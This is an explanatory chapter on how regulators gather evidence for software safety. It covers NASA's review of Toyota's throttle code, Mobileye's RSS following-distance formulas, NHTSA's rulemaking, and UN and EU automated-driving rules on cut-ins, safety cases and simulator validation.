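US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) usually examines a car's software only after drivers complain, whereas the British nuclear regulator can ask for better evidence before a robot starts work. In 2010 a wave of complaints led NHTSA to commission model checking of Toyota's throttle software. In 2020 it asked the public whether mathematical rules for safe driving could become part of a federal standard, but it has not adopted such a standard.

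### NASA's search of Toyota's throttle software

Starting with the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle with sensors, a motor and software. Some drivers reported that their cars had sped up by themselves. NHTSA asked NASA whether the electronic throttle had weaknesses that could realistically cause this. According to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011), about 9,700 of the 427,000 complaints that NHTSA received from 2000 to 2010 described unintended acceleration, and 3,054 of those involved Toyotas.

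Road testing was unlikely to settle the matter, because people reported such events only about once in 1.4 billion miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to drive 4.2 billion miles without one to show that the true rate was no higher than that. Toyota reported 35 million miles of whole-vehicle testing between 2005 and 2010. Even with no such events, that testing could only rule out a rate above about one in 12 million miles.

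NASA studied Toyota's code, mainly that of the four-cylinder 2005 Camry. Its engineers worked from April to August 2010 in guarded rooms at a Toyota building and a law firm in California. They used computers that Toyota supplied and agreed not to take any source code away. They began with static analysis, in which a tool looks for suspicious patterns in a program without running it. They used several tools because each finds different things, and the warnings overlapped very little.

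They then used the model checker Spin. The ideal, NASA explained in its software appendix, would have been a model of the entire throttle system and a claim such as "the throttle is never wide open unless the pedal is fully pressed". That requires a second model, of everything the car's sensors might report, and Toyota had never built one. The team had no time to build it from scratch, so it modelled six smaller parts that seemed most likely to cause trouble:

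| Part of the software | Result |
|---|---|
| Blocking interruptions while a task uses shared data | Verified |
| Learning the pedal's released position | Inconclusive |
| Reading the sensors | Potential issue |
| Operating the motor drive chip | Verified |
| Reading the processor's input ports | Verified |
| Producing the pulses that move the throttle | Potential issue |

Both potential issues depended on unrealistic delays, and the team could not connect either of them to unintended acceleration.

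The first result in the table shows how narrow such a proof can be. If one task interrupts another halfway through an update, it may read a mixture of old and new values. Toyota's code sometimes prevents this by blocking interruptions. A routine that has blocked them may call a second routine that blocks them again, and the second must not lift the block while the first still needs it. Spin checked every order in which two tasks could run and confirmed within a fraction of a second that the second routine never lifts the block too early.

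But the result applies only where programmers used the block. NASA counted 865 uses of it in code with more than 11,000 shared variables. Many of those variables may not need protection, but somebody has to check each one. Toyota said its engineers had done so by hand. NASA estimated that a thorough check would take 17 to 34 weeks. It inspected only a small random sample and found no discrepancies in it.

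NASA found no path to unintended acceleration in more than 280,000 lines of code, but it did find a hardware weakness. In one pedal, a tin whisker, a hair-like crystal that can grow from tin plating, had partly short-circuited the two position sensors. In theory, a second fault of a specific kind could then have opened the throttle. Warranty records did not contain the error codes that such faults should have left.

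NASA warned that the lack of proof against the throttle system "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of analysis or testing could show that such complex electronics and software were free of errors. NHTSA published a separate assessment. The transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, then made a stronger claim than NASA had, announcing that high-speed unintended acceleration in Toyotas had no electronic cause.

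In 2013 a software expert for the plaintiffs who had studied Toyota's code told an Oklahoma court that it contained bugs that could cause unintended acceleration. The jury found Toyota liable for a fatal crash in a 2005 Camry, the model year that NASA had examined most closely. The verdict showed that LaHood's announcement had not settled the question, although it did not establish which bug, if any, caused the crash.

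For an agency that investigates defects, formal analysis is most useful when it finds a possible fault. A realistic counterexample would have given NHTSA a specific fault to test for on a car and perhaps grounds for a recall. Verifying three models of small components could not rule out a fault elsewhere.

### Promising not to cause a crash

Toyota's throttle had an obvious specification, to open only as far as the driver asks, but a self-driving car needs a specification for driving itself, which is less obvious. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, an Intel-owned maker of driver-assistance technology.

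They thought the public would accept self-driving cars only if the cars caused about one death per billion hours of driving, roughly a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. Like Kalra and Paddock, they thought test driving could not show this, since it would take about 30 billion miles after every software change. They did not trust simulation either, because a new version of the software might make an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers, and a simulator that was accurate for the old version might not reproduce their reaction.

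Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also ruled out a promise that the car will never be in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with others in front, behind and on both sides, cannot stop one of them from swerving into it. They promised instead that the car will never cause a crash, and based this on four rules:

- Keep far enough behind the car in front to stop if it brakes hard.
- Leave enough room at the sides, and do not cut in too closely.
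- Respect right of way, but do not insist on it if another driver fails to yield.
- Be careful where something may be hidden, such as a child behind a parked car.

The last rule limits speed. If a child could step out 10 metres ahead, a car that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s² must go no faster than about 8 m/s, or 30 km/h.

RSS assigns responsibility by a common-sense standard, which may differ from the law. If another car runs a red light, RSS requires the self-driving car to stop if it has time. If the self-driving car has time but does not stop, it shares the responsibility.

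### Working out the following distance

The first rule becomes a formula once somebody decides how badly things might go. Suppose the front car suddenly brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The rear car needs some time to respond, and in the worst case it is speeding up during that time. It then brakes at some guaranteed minimum rate until it stops. The safe gap is the distance the rear car covers in all this, minus the distance the front car covers while stopping:

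d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2c

Here v is the rear car's speed, u the front car's speed, ρ the response time, a the rear car's greatest acceleration while responding, b its guaranteed braking and c the front car's hardest braking. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Take two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s² and a front car that brakes at up to 8 m/s². While responding, the rear car travels 12.75 metres and reaches 26 m/s. The rest depends on its brakes:

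| | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance while responding | 12.75 m | 12.75 m |
| Distance while braking from 26 m/s | 84.5 m | 56.3 m |
| Front car's stopping distance | 39.1 m | 39.1 m |
| Minimum gap | 58.2 m | 30.0 m |

The choice of braking rate affects how much traffic a road can carry. If all cars were 5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum gap, one lane could carry about 1,400 cars an hour at the lower rate and 2,600 at the higher one. Mathematics cannot determine how much capacity to give up for a larger safety margin. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads.

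The safety proof is a little like the one for ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system, in that it shows the car can always get from a safe position to a safe stop. As soon as the gap falls below the minimum, each car has a "proper response". The rear car must brake at the guaranteed rate or harder once its response time is up, and the front car must not brake harder than the assumed maximum. If both comply, they cannot collide, so in any collision at least one of them broke the rule and is responsible.

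RSS also sets a safe sideways distance. Two cars can collide only when they are too close both lengthways and sideways, so the required response depends on which distance was still safe just before the danger began. If a car drifts over from the next lane, the sideways distance was the safe one, so both cars must stop moving towards each other. If the other driver cuts in anyway, the self-driving car must also brake, even though it is not responsible.

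### What the theorem takes for granted

The formula depends on accurate measurements of the car's surroundings. In the example, if the sensors overestimate the front car's speed by 2 m/s, the calculated gap is about 6.5 metres too short. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treated perception separately, using statistics. They argued that by combining several sensing systems, a developer could support the one-in-a-billion target with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion. This works only if the systems rarely make the same mistake at the same time. Knight and Leveson found that a similar assumption failed when they tested separately written programs.

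The car also has to brake as hard as the formula assumes. If its 30-metre gap is based on braking at 6 m/s², but it manages only 4 m/s² on a wet road, it will hit the stopped car in front at about 15 m/s (54 km/h).

Other drivers can break the assumptions too. If the front car in the same example slows at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the self-driving car will run into it at nearly 10 m/s. Under RSS, the front driver would be responsible and the theorem would remain true, but people could still be hurt. A regulator whose job is to reduce deaths has to consider such crashes as well as the ones a self-driving car causes.

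The original formula also missed a case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumed that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's hardest braking. The cars are then closest when both have stopped, so the formula only compares stopping distances. But suppose a self-driving car that can brake at 8 m/s² follows a lorry that can manage only 5 m/s², both at 25 m/s. The car would stop in a shorter distance than the lorry, so the formula allows a gap of zero. However, the lorry slows first, and the car closes in by about 3 metres before its stronger brakes take effect. Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast extended the formula in 2019 to cover collisions partway through braking, and showed that slopes and changing road grip complicate it further. To produce a machine-checked proof, somebody would have had to state the braking assumption, but they could still have missed that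 real traffic can violate it.

Ichiro Hasuo, a computer scientist at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, describes each RSS rule as a condition paired with a proper response. The theorem guarantees only that if the condition holds when the response begins, and everyone stays within the assumed limits, no collision happens during the response. The contracts Airbus proved about its code have the same form.

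This form suits a runtime monitor like NASA's Safeguard. An ordinary planner drives the car while the condition holds, and a much simpler controller carries out the proper response when the condition is about to fail. Hasuo and his colleagues have also extended the method to responses that must achieve a goal, such as changing lanes several times to reach the hard shoulder, because a car that only avoids collisions might stop in a dangerous place.

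### NHTSA considers three ways to measure danger

In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), NHTSA sought comments on several ideas, including RSS. The document was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which lets an agency ask questions before it proposes a rule. NHTSA divided an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving, into four functions: sensing, perception, planning and control. RSS is mainly about planning.

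NHTSA described RSS as a mathematical model that turns common-sense driving rules into limits on behaviour. It also described Safety Force Field, a method from the chip company NVIDIA. This method gives each road user a safety procedure, such as braking to a stop, and calculates the space each would need to carry it out. A car must act before its space overlaps with another's. Like RSS, the method is meant to keep the car out of situations it cannot escape.

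The third candidate was the Instantaneous Safety Metric, which NHTSA researchers published in 2017. It takes a snapshot of traffic, works out the paths each vehicle could physically take over the next few moments, and counts how many combinations end in a crash. If two cars each have ten possible actions and seven of the 100 combinations lead to a collision, the score might be 7%. Five cars would have 100,000 combinations, so the calculation quickly becomes slow as cars are added. A later version, MPrISM, assumes that the self-driving car makes the best choices it can and that everyone else makes the worst, and it can run on live data.

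RSS assumes that other road users stay within reasonable limits, while MPrISM allows for the worst they could do within a short period. MPrISM can therefore register danger in the crowded middle lane, where the self-driving car has done nothing wrong under RSS. This makes MPrISM useful for comparing how exposed different cars are to danger, but nobody could require a car to always avoid danger that ordinary traffic creates.

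NHTSA suggested that a future standard might require an ADS to follow a defensive driving model similar to any of the three. It thought this could reduce some risks but not all of them, and that much would depend on how well the developer implemented the model. It also thought defensive driving might help an ADS obey traffic law. A rule against driving "recklessly" is harder for an ADS to apply than a posted speed limit, and keeping a calculated safe distance might be an indirect way to obey it.

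The notice invited comments on rule-based and statistical methods, and on how much evidence and argument a reliable safety demonstration would need, but NHTSA took no position on these questions. It also said that requiring specific levels of driving competence would be premature, because no mature system was on sale for it to test.

### Why a federal standard has to be a test

US law makes it difficult for NHTSA to require a proof. Each Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety, and be objective. Courts have interpreted "objective" to mean that a test gives identical results under identical conditions and that compliance depends on measurement rather than opinion.

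A manufacturer can already use a proof when it certifies its own car, since it may choose any reasonable method. But if the car fails NHTSA's test, the proof will not make it compliant.

A proof assistant gives the same answer each time it checks a proof, so the checking could arguably count as objective. It is harder to decide whether the model represents the road accurately, whether the sensors are accurate enough and whether the assumptions about other drivers are reasonable. British nuclear inspectors make judgements like these when they assess a safety case, but NHTSA would have to turn each one into a measurement.

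A theorem's conclusions are easier to test than the theorem itself. NHTSA could have a self-driving car follow another car at 25 m/s on a dry track and fail it if the gap fell below 30 metres. RSS would supply the pass mark, and nobody would have to submit a proof. But the agency would first have to justify the braking rate used to calculate that distance, and a pass would cover only that manoeuvre in those conditions. NHTSA had the same worry about a standard obstacle course, which it thought might be necessary but was unlikely to be sufficient, because no course could reproduce the endless variety of real traffic.

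An earlier failure helps explain NHTSA's caution. In the 1970s the agency required heavy trucks to stop in much shorter distances without locking their wheels. To meet the rule, manufacturers had to fit antilock computers, which proved unreliable, and some trucks lost their brakes entirely. In 1978 a federal appeals court struck down the requirements as neither reasonable nor practicable when they took effect. NHTSA cited the case as a reason not to regulate self-driving technology before it was ready. The same objection could apply to a following-distance formula later found to overlook a driving situation.

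NHTSA recognised that standards for the development process can address rare situations and reliability over a vehicle's lifetime, which a one-time test of a finished car cannot verify. It discussed three such standards, including UL 4600, which is built around a safety case. It considered using guidance to encourage developers to write safety cases, and perhaps to disclose them, because guidance doesn't have to meet the strict legal conditions for a mandatory standard. Developers could include a proof in their safety case, but they could also ignore the guidance.

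### What the industry standard kept

The engineering association IEEE took up part of RSS in a standard, IEEE 2846, published in 2022. It covers the assumptions about other road users that a safety model for automated driving should include. For example, the developer has to consider how hard a car in front might brake and how fast a pedestrian near the road might move.

The standard therefore kept the principle that a safety claim depends on explicit limits on what others may reasonably do. It neither requires the RSS formula nor sets numerical values. Companies with different models could agree on this much, and a developer can apply the standard without accepting Mobileye's idea of responsibility.

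The standard left out the numbers that determine how cautious a car will be. In the worked example, two developers could consider the same list of assumptions but keep gaps of 30 and 58 metres. A regulator could use the standard to ask both for their figures, but would still have to decide which figures were acceptable. European researchers have since compared RSS with other models of a careful driver.

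### Exemptions, crash reports and a promised standard

NHTSA came closest to a federal review of safety cases with AV STEP, a programme it proposed in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025 and later withdrew. Independent assessors would have examined participating companies' safety cases and safety management, but companies could have avoided showing their evidence by not joining.

NHTSA has since relied more on exemptions, as it explains in *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance*, published on 31 July 2026. A company that wants to sell or commercially operate a vehicle that lacks the required driver's controls, for example, can ask NHTSA to exempt the vehicle from the standards it does not meet. On two of the four legal grounds for exemption, the applicant must show that the vehicle or a new safety feature provides at least as much safety as the standards do.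 NHTSA must publish the application and invite comments before it decides.

When a company requests an exemption, the agency weighs evidence before the vehicle goes into service and can attach conditions. This review happens only because the vehicle doesn't meet an existing standard. A company that installs the same driving software in a car with a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors may not need an exemption. The level of federal scrutiny can therefore depend more on the car's equipment than on how well its software drives.

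In June 2025 NHTSA changed how it manages these exemptions. It used to set one list of conditions for a vehicle's entire life, which did not suit software that keeps changing. Now it can first authorise a small, slow operation in one area and extend the permission later. This resembles approving a few delivery drones first and letting flight hours accumulate, and it poses a similar risk to bystanders.

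NHTSA has also issued interim guidance on what applicants should submit, which includes a section for self-driving vehicles. The agency asked for comments on that guidance in the July 2026 notice, but did not ask whether it should require safety cases or formal verification.

Evidence after deployment comes from crash reports, which NHTSA has required since 2021. From mid-June to the end of 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver-assistance systems that a person must supervise. Between June 2025 and July 2026, the agency's follow-up contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. The counts do not give a crash rate because they omit miles driven, but the reports can direct investigators to a fault, much as drivers' complaints led them to Toyota's throttle.

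Most of the detailed changes to standards that NHTSA proposed in the first half of 2026 concerned equipment for human drivers. For example, vehicles without manual controls would no longer need windscreen wipers or a display showing the selected gear. On 10 March the agency announced that it was starting work on performance requirements for the driving itself, which it expects to lead to at least one federal standard. By the end of July it had announced no further steps, and it repeated that any requirement would have to be objective.

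On 24 June 2026 the United States voted for a global regulation on automated driving. The draft NHTSA had put out for comment in January required manufacturers to submit a valid safety case. To put that requirement into a federal standard, the agency would have to find an objective way to decide whether a safety case is valid.

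## UN and European rules for automated driving

Unlike NHTSA, authorities in Europe and Japan approve a new type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, so they had to decide in advance what evidence would be enough for a self-driving car. The first UN rules, from 2021, compared the car with a careful human driver and turned part of that comparison into a formula. Later rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety case. A safety case can include a proof, but regulators have put much more work into deciding when to trust a simulation.

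### A formula for preventable crashes

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver has to take over when the system signals. The original rules limited these systems to 60 km/h, but amendments that took effect in January 2023 allow speeds up to 130 km/h.

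*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) prohibits an active automated driving system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". As Mobileye's researchers had pointed out, nobody can guarantee that a car will never be in a crash, so regulators needed a way to decide which crashes were preventable. They chose a competent and careful human driver as the minimum benchmark. The system must also avoid any other collision that it can avoid safely.

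One common danger on a motorway is a cut-in, in which a slower vehicle moves into the lane just ahead. The regulation measures the danger by the time to collision, which is the gap between the vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. The system has to prevent a crash if, when the other vehicle enters the lane, the time to collision in seconds is more than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35

Here v is the closing speed in metres per second, and 6 is a braking rate in m/s². At that rate, a car needs v²/12 metres to lose a closing speed of v. Dividing this distance by v gives a time of v/12 seconds. The other 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before the brakes are fully on.

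At a closing speed of 10 m/s (36 km/h), the threshold is 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.2 seconds, which is a gap of about 12 metres. If a lorry cuts in 9 metres ahead, the car does not have to avoid it under the formula. The formula assumes that the lorry keeps a constant speed and that its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

The formula gives a definite answer for every gap and closing speed, so it could serve as a specification for a proof about the car's planning software. The regulation instead requires the manufacturer to demonstrate compliance in track and road tests. For untested conditions, the manufacturer must convince a technical service, an organisation that does assessments for the approval authority, during an inspection of the manufacturer's safety approach.

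### Choosing a model driver

The regulation also contains models of a human driver, which regulators can apply to a wider range of situations. If the modelled driver would have avoided a crash, the system is expected to avoid it too. The original model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches its full braking rate of about 7.6 m/s² 0.6 seconds later. It does nothing before it starts braking, whereas a careful person might ease off the accelerator when a lorry drifts towards the lane marking.

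Konstantinos Mattas and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined this weakness in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022). They compared four models: the two in the original regulation, Mobileye's RSS, and their own Fuzzy Safety Model. The comparison covered the regulation's three kinds of motorway event, in which another vehicle cuts in, moves out of the lane to reveal something slower ahead, or brakes in front. They checked which situations each model classified as preventable and compared those classifications with real traffic data.

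The regulation's two models and RSS allow only two responses, doing nothing or braking fully. The Fuzzy Safety Model also allows gentle braking in advance. It uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "this gap is dangerous" can be partly true. In a simplified version of the model with invented figures, a 50-metre gap is completely safe and a 30-metre gap calls for the strongest comfortable braking, 4 m/s². A 40-metre gap is then half dangerous, so the modelled driver brakes at 2 m/s².

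Gentle braking before a cut-in can let a car avoid a collision that would otherwise have been unpreventable. If the car in the earlier example slows at 2 m/s² during the second before the lorry crosses the line, the closing speed falls from 10 m/s to 8 m/s, and the gap required by the regulation's formula falls from about 12 metres to about 8. The car will also be a metre further back than if it had not slowed.

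Mattas and colleagues found that anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable situations, and that their model was the most suitable of the four when checked against real traffic. They were testing their own model against competitors, so an independent test would have been more convincing. Regulators still adopted it, and the 2023 version of the regulation includes this Fuzzy Safety Model alongside the original model driver and requires systems to show "anticipatory behaviour". A more capable model driver makes the rules stricter, because the system has to prevent every crash that the model driver could.

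RSS was the model designed with a safety proof in mind, but it did not come out best in this comparison. Its theorem guarantees that cars will not collide if everyone follows its rules. The regulators, however, had to decide what a good driver could still do when somebody else cut in badly, and agreement with real traffic was better evidence for that than a theorem that assumes everyone behaves properly.

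A later study at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden compared both of the model drivers now in the regulation with real drivers in safety-critical situations (Olleja 2026, *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*). It found that the models did not perform like the competent and careful drivers they were supposed to represent.

Olleja also concludes that regulators should not base safety targets only on how people are observed to drive. Even careful drivers sometimes look away from the road, and they adapt only modestly to the extra risk of following closely. A manufacturer could in principle prove that its planner avoids every crash that the model driver avoids, but if the model driver does not represent a careful human well, the proof will not show that the car is as safe as a careful human driver.

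### Europe's rules for vehicles without a driver

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a set area, travel on a fixed route or park themselves. It requires several kinds of evidence. First, the approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety management system, meaning its processes for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting the vehicle. The resulting certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it if the manufacturer does not promptly correct serious failings.

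The manufacturer submits documents arguing that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. The authority checks samples of this argument to see whether it is logical and whether the company has built what the documents describe. Confidential analysis can stay at the company's premises, where inspectors can read it. Inspectors also test the vehicle on a track and on the road, choosing the speeds and other conditions themselves, and simulate faults in individual components to see how the vehicle reacts. After approval, the manufacturer has to report safety-relevant incidents.

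The European regulation has its own cut-in formula, with a threshold of v/2β + ρ + τ/2. The braking rate is β, the delay before braking starts is ρ, and the time the brakes take to reach full force is τ. For most vehicles these are 6 m/s², 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. A vehicle with standing or unbelted passengers may brake at only 2.4 m/s² when another vehicle cuts in, so it has to avoid fewer crashes:

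| Closing speed | UN Regulation 157 | EU, most vehicles | EU, standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 0.81 s | 0.71 s | 1.32 s |
| 40 km/h | 1.28 s | 1.18 s | 2.47 s |
| 60 km/h | 1.74 s | 1.64 s | 3.63 s |

It is easy to prove that a vehicle with these brakes can meet the requirement. If the braking force rises steadily over the 0.3 seconds, the vehicle closes a distance of vρ + vτ/2 + v²/2β − βτ²/24 before it matches the other's speed. The first three terms equal the gap at the threshold, and the last term leaves a margin of about 2 centimetres. The vehicle therefore just avoids the crash at any closing speed above walking pace, and a similar calculation covers lower speeds.

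However, the proof assumes the other vehicle keeps a constant speed. If it cuts in at the threshold with a closing speed of 10 m/s and then brakes at 3 m/s², the automated vehicle will hit it at about 8 m/s (29 km/h). A separate rule requires automated vehicles to avoid hitting a leading vehicle that brakes fully, but it does not apply if another vehicle has just cut in. The manufacturer still has a general duty to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions, and would have to decide for itself how much braking by the other vehicle to allow for.

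The regulation specifies some assumptions that the IEEE standard left open. For example, a manufacturer may assume that when an automated vehicle joins a road, a driver with right of way will react within 1.5 seconds and can slow at up to 3 m/s². The manufacturer may use different figures if it documents them, shows that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk, and supports them with data from vehicles in service.

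For overall safety, the European Commission suggests a target of no more than one death per ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. Demonstrating this by the 3/n rule would take 30 million hours without a death. A thousand vehicles running day and night would need almost three and a half years, so a manufacturer seeking its first approval needs other evidence.

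Two provisions could allow that evidence to include a proof. First, the manufacturer must show that the vehicle is "safely controlled" in untested conditions that could occur in service. A proof could help because it is not limited to tested cases. Second, the manufacturer must analyse hazards systematically. The regulation suggests methods such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers start from a possible accident and work back to its causes, but allows "any similar process".

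These suggested methods rely on people to identify and reason about failures, and do not include formal proof. Assessors must be competent in two industry standards: ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and another that covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. ISO 26262 lists formal verification as one way to check software, but the regulation does not require assessors to be experts in formal verification. A manufacturer that submitted a long machine-checked proof might therefore have to help the authority find somebody who could judge it.

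A proof would not replace the physical tests either. The authority has to conduct or witness a minimum set of tests for the situations the vehicle will meet, such as a pedestrian crossing the lane or a lead vehicle braking at 6 m/s² or more. Airbus could drop some unit tests once it had a proof, but a vehicle manufacturer would still have to pass every relevant physical test.

### Two new sets of UN rules

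In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved two sets of rules for automated driving systems in general, with the same technical basis but under different treaties. One set, a global technical regulation, is for parties to a 1998 agreement, including the United States and China. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), part of an online catalogue of UN vehicle documents, records that twelve parties, including both countries and the European Union, voted for it on 24 June and three abstained.

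The UN's global technical regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems does not bind anyone directly. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as a template that each country decides how to use. Under the procedure set out in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party is expected to start work on adding some or all of the regulation to its national rules, and must explain in writing if it decides it can't.

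The other set, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. It is still legally a draft. The United Nations (2026) gave notice on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object within six months, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027.

Both sets of rules require an audited safety management system, a safety case, and monitoring after the vehicle goes on sale. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that manufacturers must also use simulation, track tests and road trials, and that the system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. But according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the group that wrote the rules said they rely more on safety management, the safety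 case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

This is a sensible change for vehicles that drive in cities. Regulators could write a formula for a motorway cut-in because it involves only a few measurable quantities, but they could not do the same for every junction, cyclist and set of roadworks. However, two authorities might reach different conclusions about the same safety case. Under Regulation 185, manufacturers could take a case to the most lenient authority and then sell the vehicle in other countries.

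Regulators are writing a guidance document to make decisions more consistent. They could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). They have found it difficult to decide how much evidence to ask for. For tests of how a vehicle falls back to a safe state, the European Commission proposed guidance in April 2026 that no longer mentioned statistical methods for choosing a sample size (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). Manufacturers would instead explain why they chose their scenarios and how many they used. That gives them flexibility, but such an explanation does not put a limit on the failure rate.

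In a September 2026 paper, the United Kingdom also pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 had no instructions for assessing them and that some instructions matched no requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Until regulators fix this, an authority may know what a vehicle has to do but not what evidence to ask for.

### Where a proof could fit

The UN's announcement and the catalogue's summaries of the new rules mention simulation, track tests and road tests, but not formal proof. Inside Global Tech explains that a safety case under these rules consists of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. This required structure would still allow a formal proof. The approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation 185, while another designated assessor may do so under the global technical regulation.

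Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car will avoid every cut-in above the European threshold. It could argue that four things together make this true:

- The sensors detect the other vehicle in time and measure its position and speed accurately enough.
- The planner orders full braking whenever the situation requires it.
- The brakes respond within the assumed time and slow the car at 6 m/s² or more.
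- The other vehicle does not brake harder than the manufacturer assumed.

The first point would need statistics from recorded driving. A proof could support the second for every speed and gap in the model. The third would need track tests on wet and dry roads, with both new and worn tyres. Traffic data could support the fourth before the car goes on sale, and monitoring could check it afterwards. The authority could then question each point separately. If it rejected the figure for wet roads, for example, the manufacturer could lower the car's speed in rain and recalculate the safe distance without redoing the whole argument.

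### Evidence for the simulator

Manufacturers are more likely to rely on simulation than on proof, because simulation can include the whole driving system and does not need a mathematical specification. But a flaw in the simulator can cause the same error in every case it runs.

Suppose a simulated car immediately detects every vehicle that cuts in, while the real car's camera takes an extra 0.2 seconds to recognise a motorcycle. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the real car gets 2 metres closer to the motorcycle before it brakes. At the European threshold, it would hit the motorcycle at about 5 m/s (18 km/h). The simulated car would avoid the collision every time, so running another million simulated cases would only increase the developer's confidence in a wrong result.

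The European regulation requires the manufacturer to show what its simulator covers, that it is valid for those situations, and that its results agree with physical tests. For example, a developer could stage 50 cut-ins on a track, simulate the same 50, and compare when the car started braking and how close it came to the other vehicle. Agreement on a dry track in daylight would support using the simulator for other speeds in those conditions, but not for heavy rain at night. Simulation cannot be the only basis for approval, even when the simulator is well supported.

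The new UN rules continue this approach. A late amendment to the global technical regulation requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that manufacturers must also show that their track and road tests are credible. This is reasonable because a test track, like a simulation, simplifies the road. A foam pedestrian on a moving platform may reflect radar differently from a person in a wet coat.

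Developers also need evidence that the situations they simulate are realistic. Serious crashes are rare, so researchers sometimes take recordings of ordinary driving and alter them until the vehicles collide. Olleja reports that crashes made this way can differ substantially from real ones. They tended to be less severe and less critical, and using them led to inaccurate estimates of how much a safety system would help. Simulations based on such crashes could therefore produce wrong estimates of a car's safety even if they modelled its brakes and sensors perfectly.

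A proof also depends on a model, but often one that assumes less about the car. A simulator has to predict what the car will do, including how the camera, software and brakes interact. The cut-in proof only requires that braking starts within 0.1 seconds, reaches full force within another 0.3 seconds, and slows the car at 6 m/s² or more. It remains valid if the real brakes perform better than these limits. Engineers can test each limit separately, and the car can monitor some of them while it drives.

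Limits that are both true and useful are hard to find. Nobody can write a simple rule for how low sunlight affects a camera's ability to recognise a cyclist. If the developer assumes the worst, that the camera sees nothing, the car can never safely move. A simulator can generate images with low sunlight to test how the system responds, although the developer then has to show that those images are realistic. Proof is therefore more useful for planning and braking, and simulation for perception.

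Data from vehicles in service can test the assumptions behind both formal proof and testing. The European Commission has studied which measurements could warn of danger before a crash, using US driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. The score is the probability that a measurement ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Time to collision is therefore useful for finding problems across a fleet, but too unreliable to show by itself that any particular moment was safe.

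According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain and the European Commission have proposed letting manufacturers replace some physical tests with virtual ones under other UN vehicle rules, using Regulation 185 as the model. If regulators agree, manufacturers could receive credit for simulation similar to the certification credit Airbus obtained for unit proof.

### When one network does all the driving

The four-part argument about cut-ins depends on the car having a separate planner. Some developers now use "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model both interprets the camera images and decides how to drive. These systems can respond more flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but they may have no planner to analyse separately. In October 2026 Japan told the UN working group that it is hard to see how such a system makes decisions, which makes it hard to reproduce the system's behaviour or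 find the cause of a crash. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed that the group first identify the problems, then discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules.

A manufacturer could put a runtime monitor between the network and the brakes and prove that the monitor enforces a safe following distance. The monitor would need its own reliable measurements of where other vehicles are. If it took them from the same network, it would also miss any vehicle that the network failed to detect.

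The Netherlands has suggested regulating AI in vehicles mainly through an audited management system covering data, training, testing and updates. It hopes to avoid special tests for each AI product and new approval for every model update. This would make frequent improvements easier, but authorities would have less evidence about the version on the road. The nuclear regulators faced the same choice with shutdown software and insisted on independent checks of the finished program as well as a good development process.

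## Using these precedents for frontier AI

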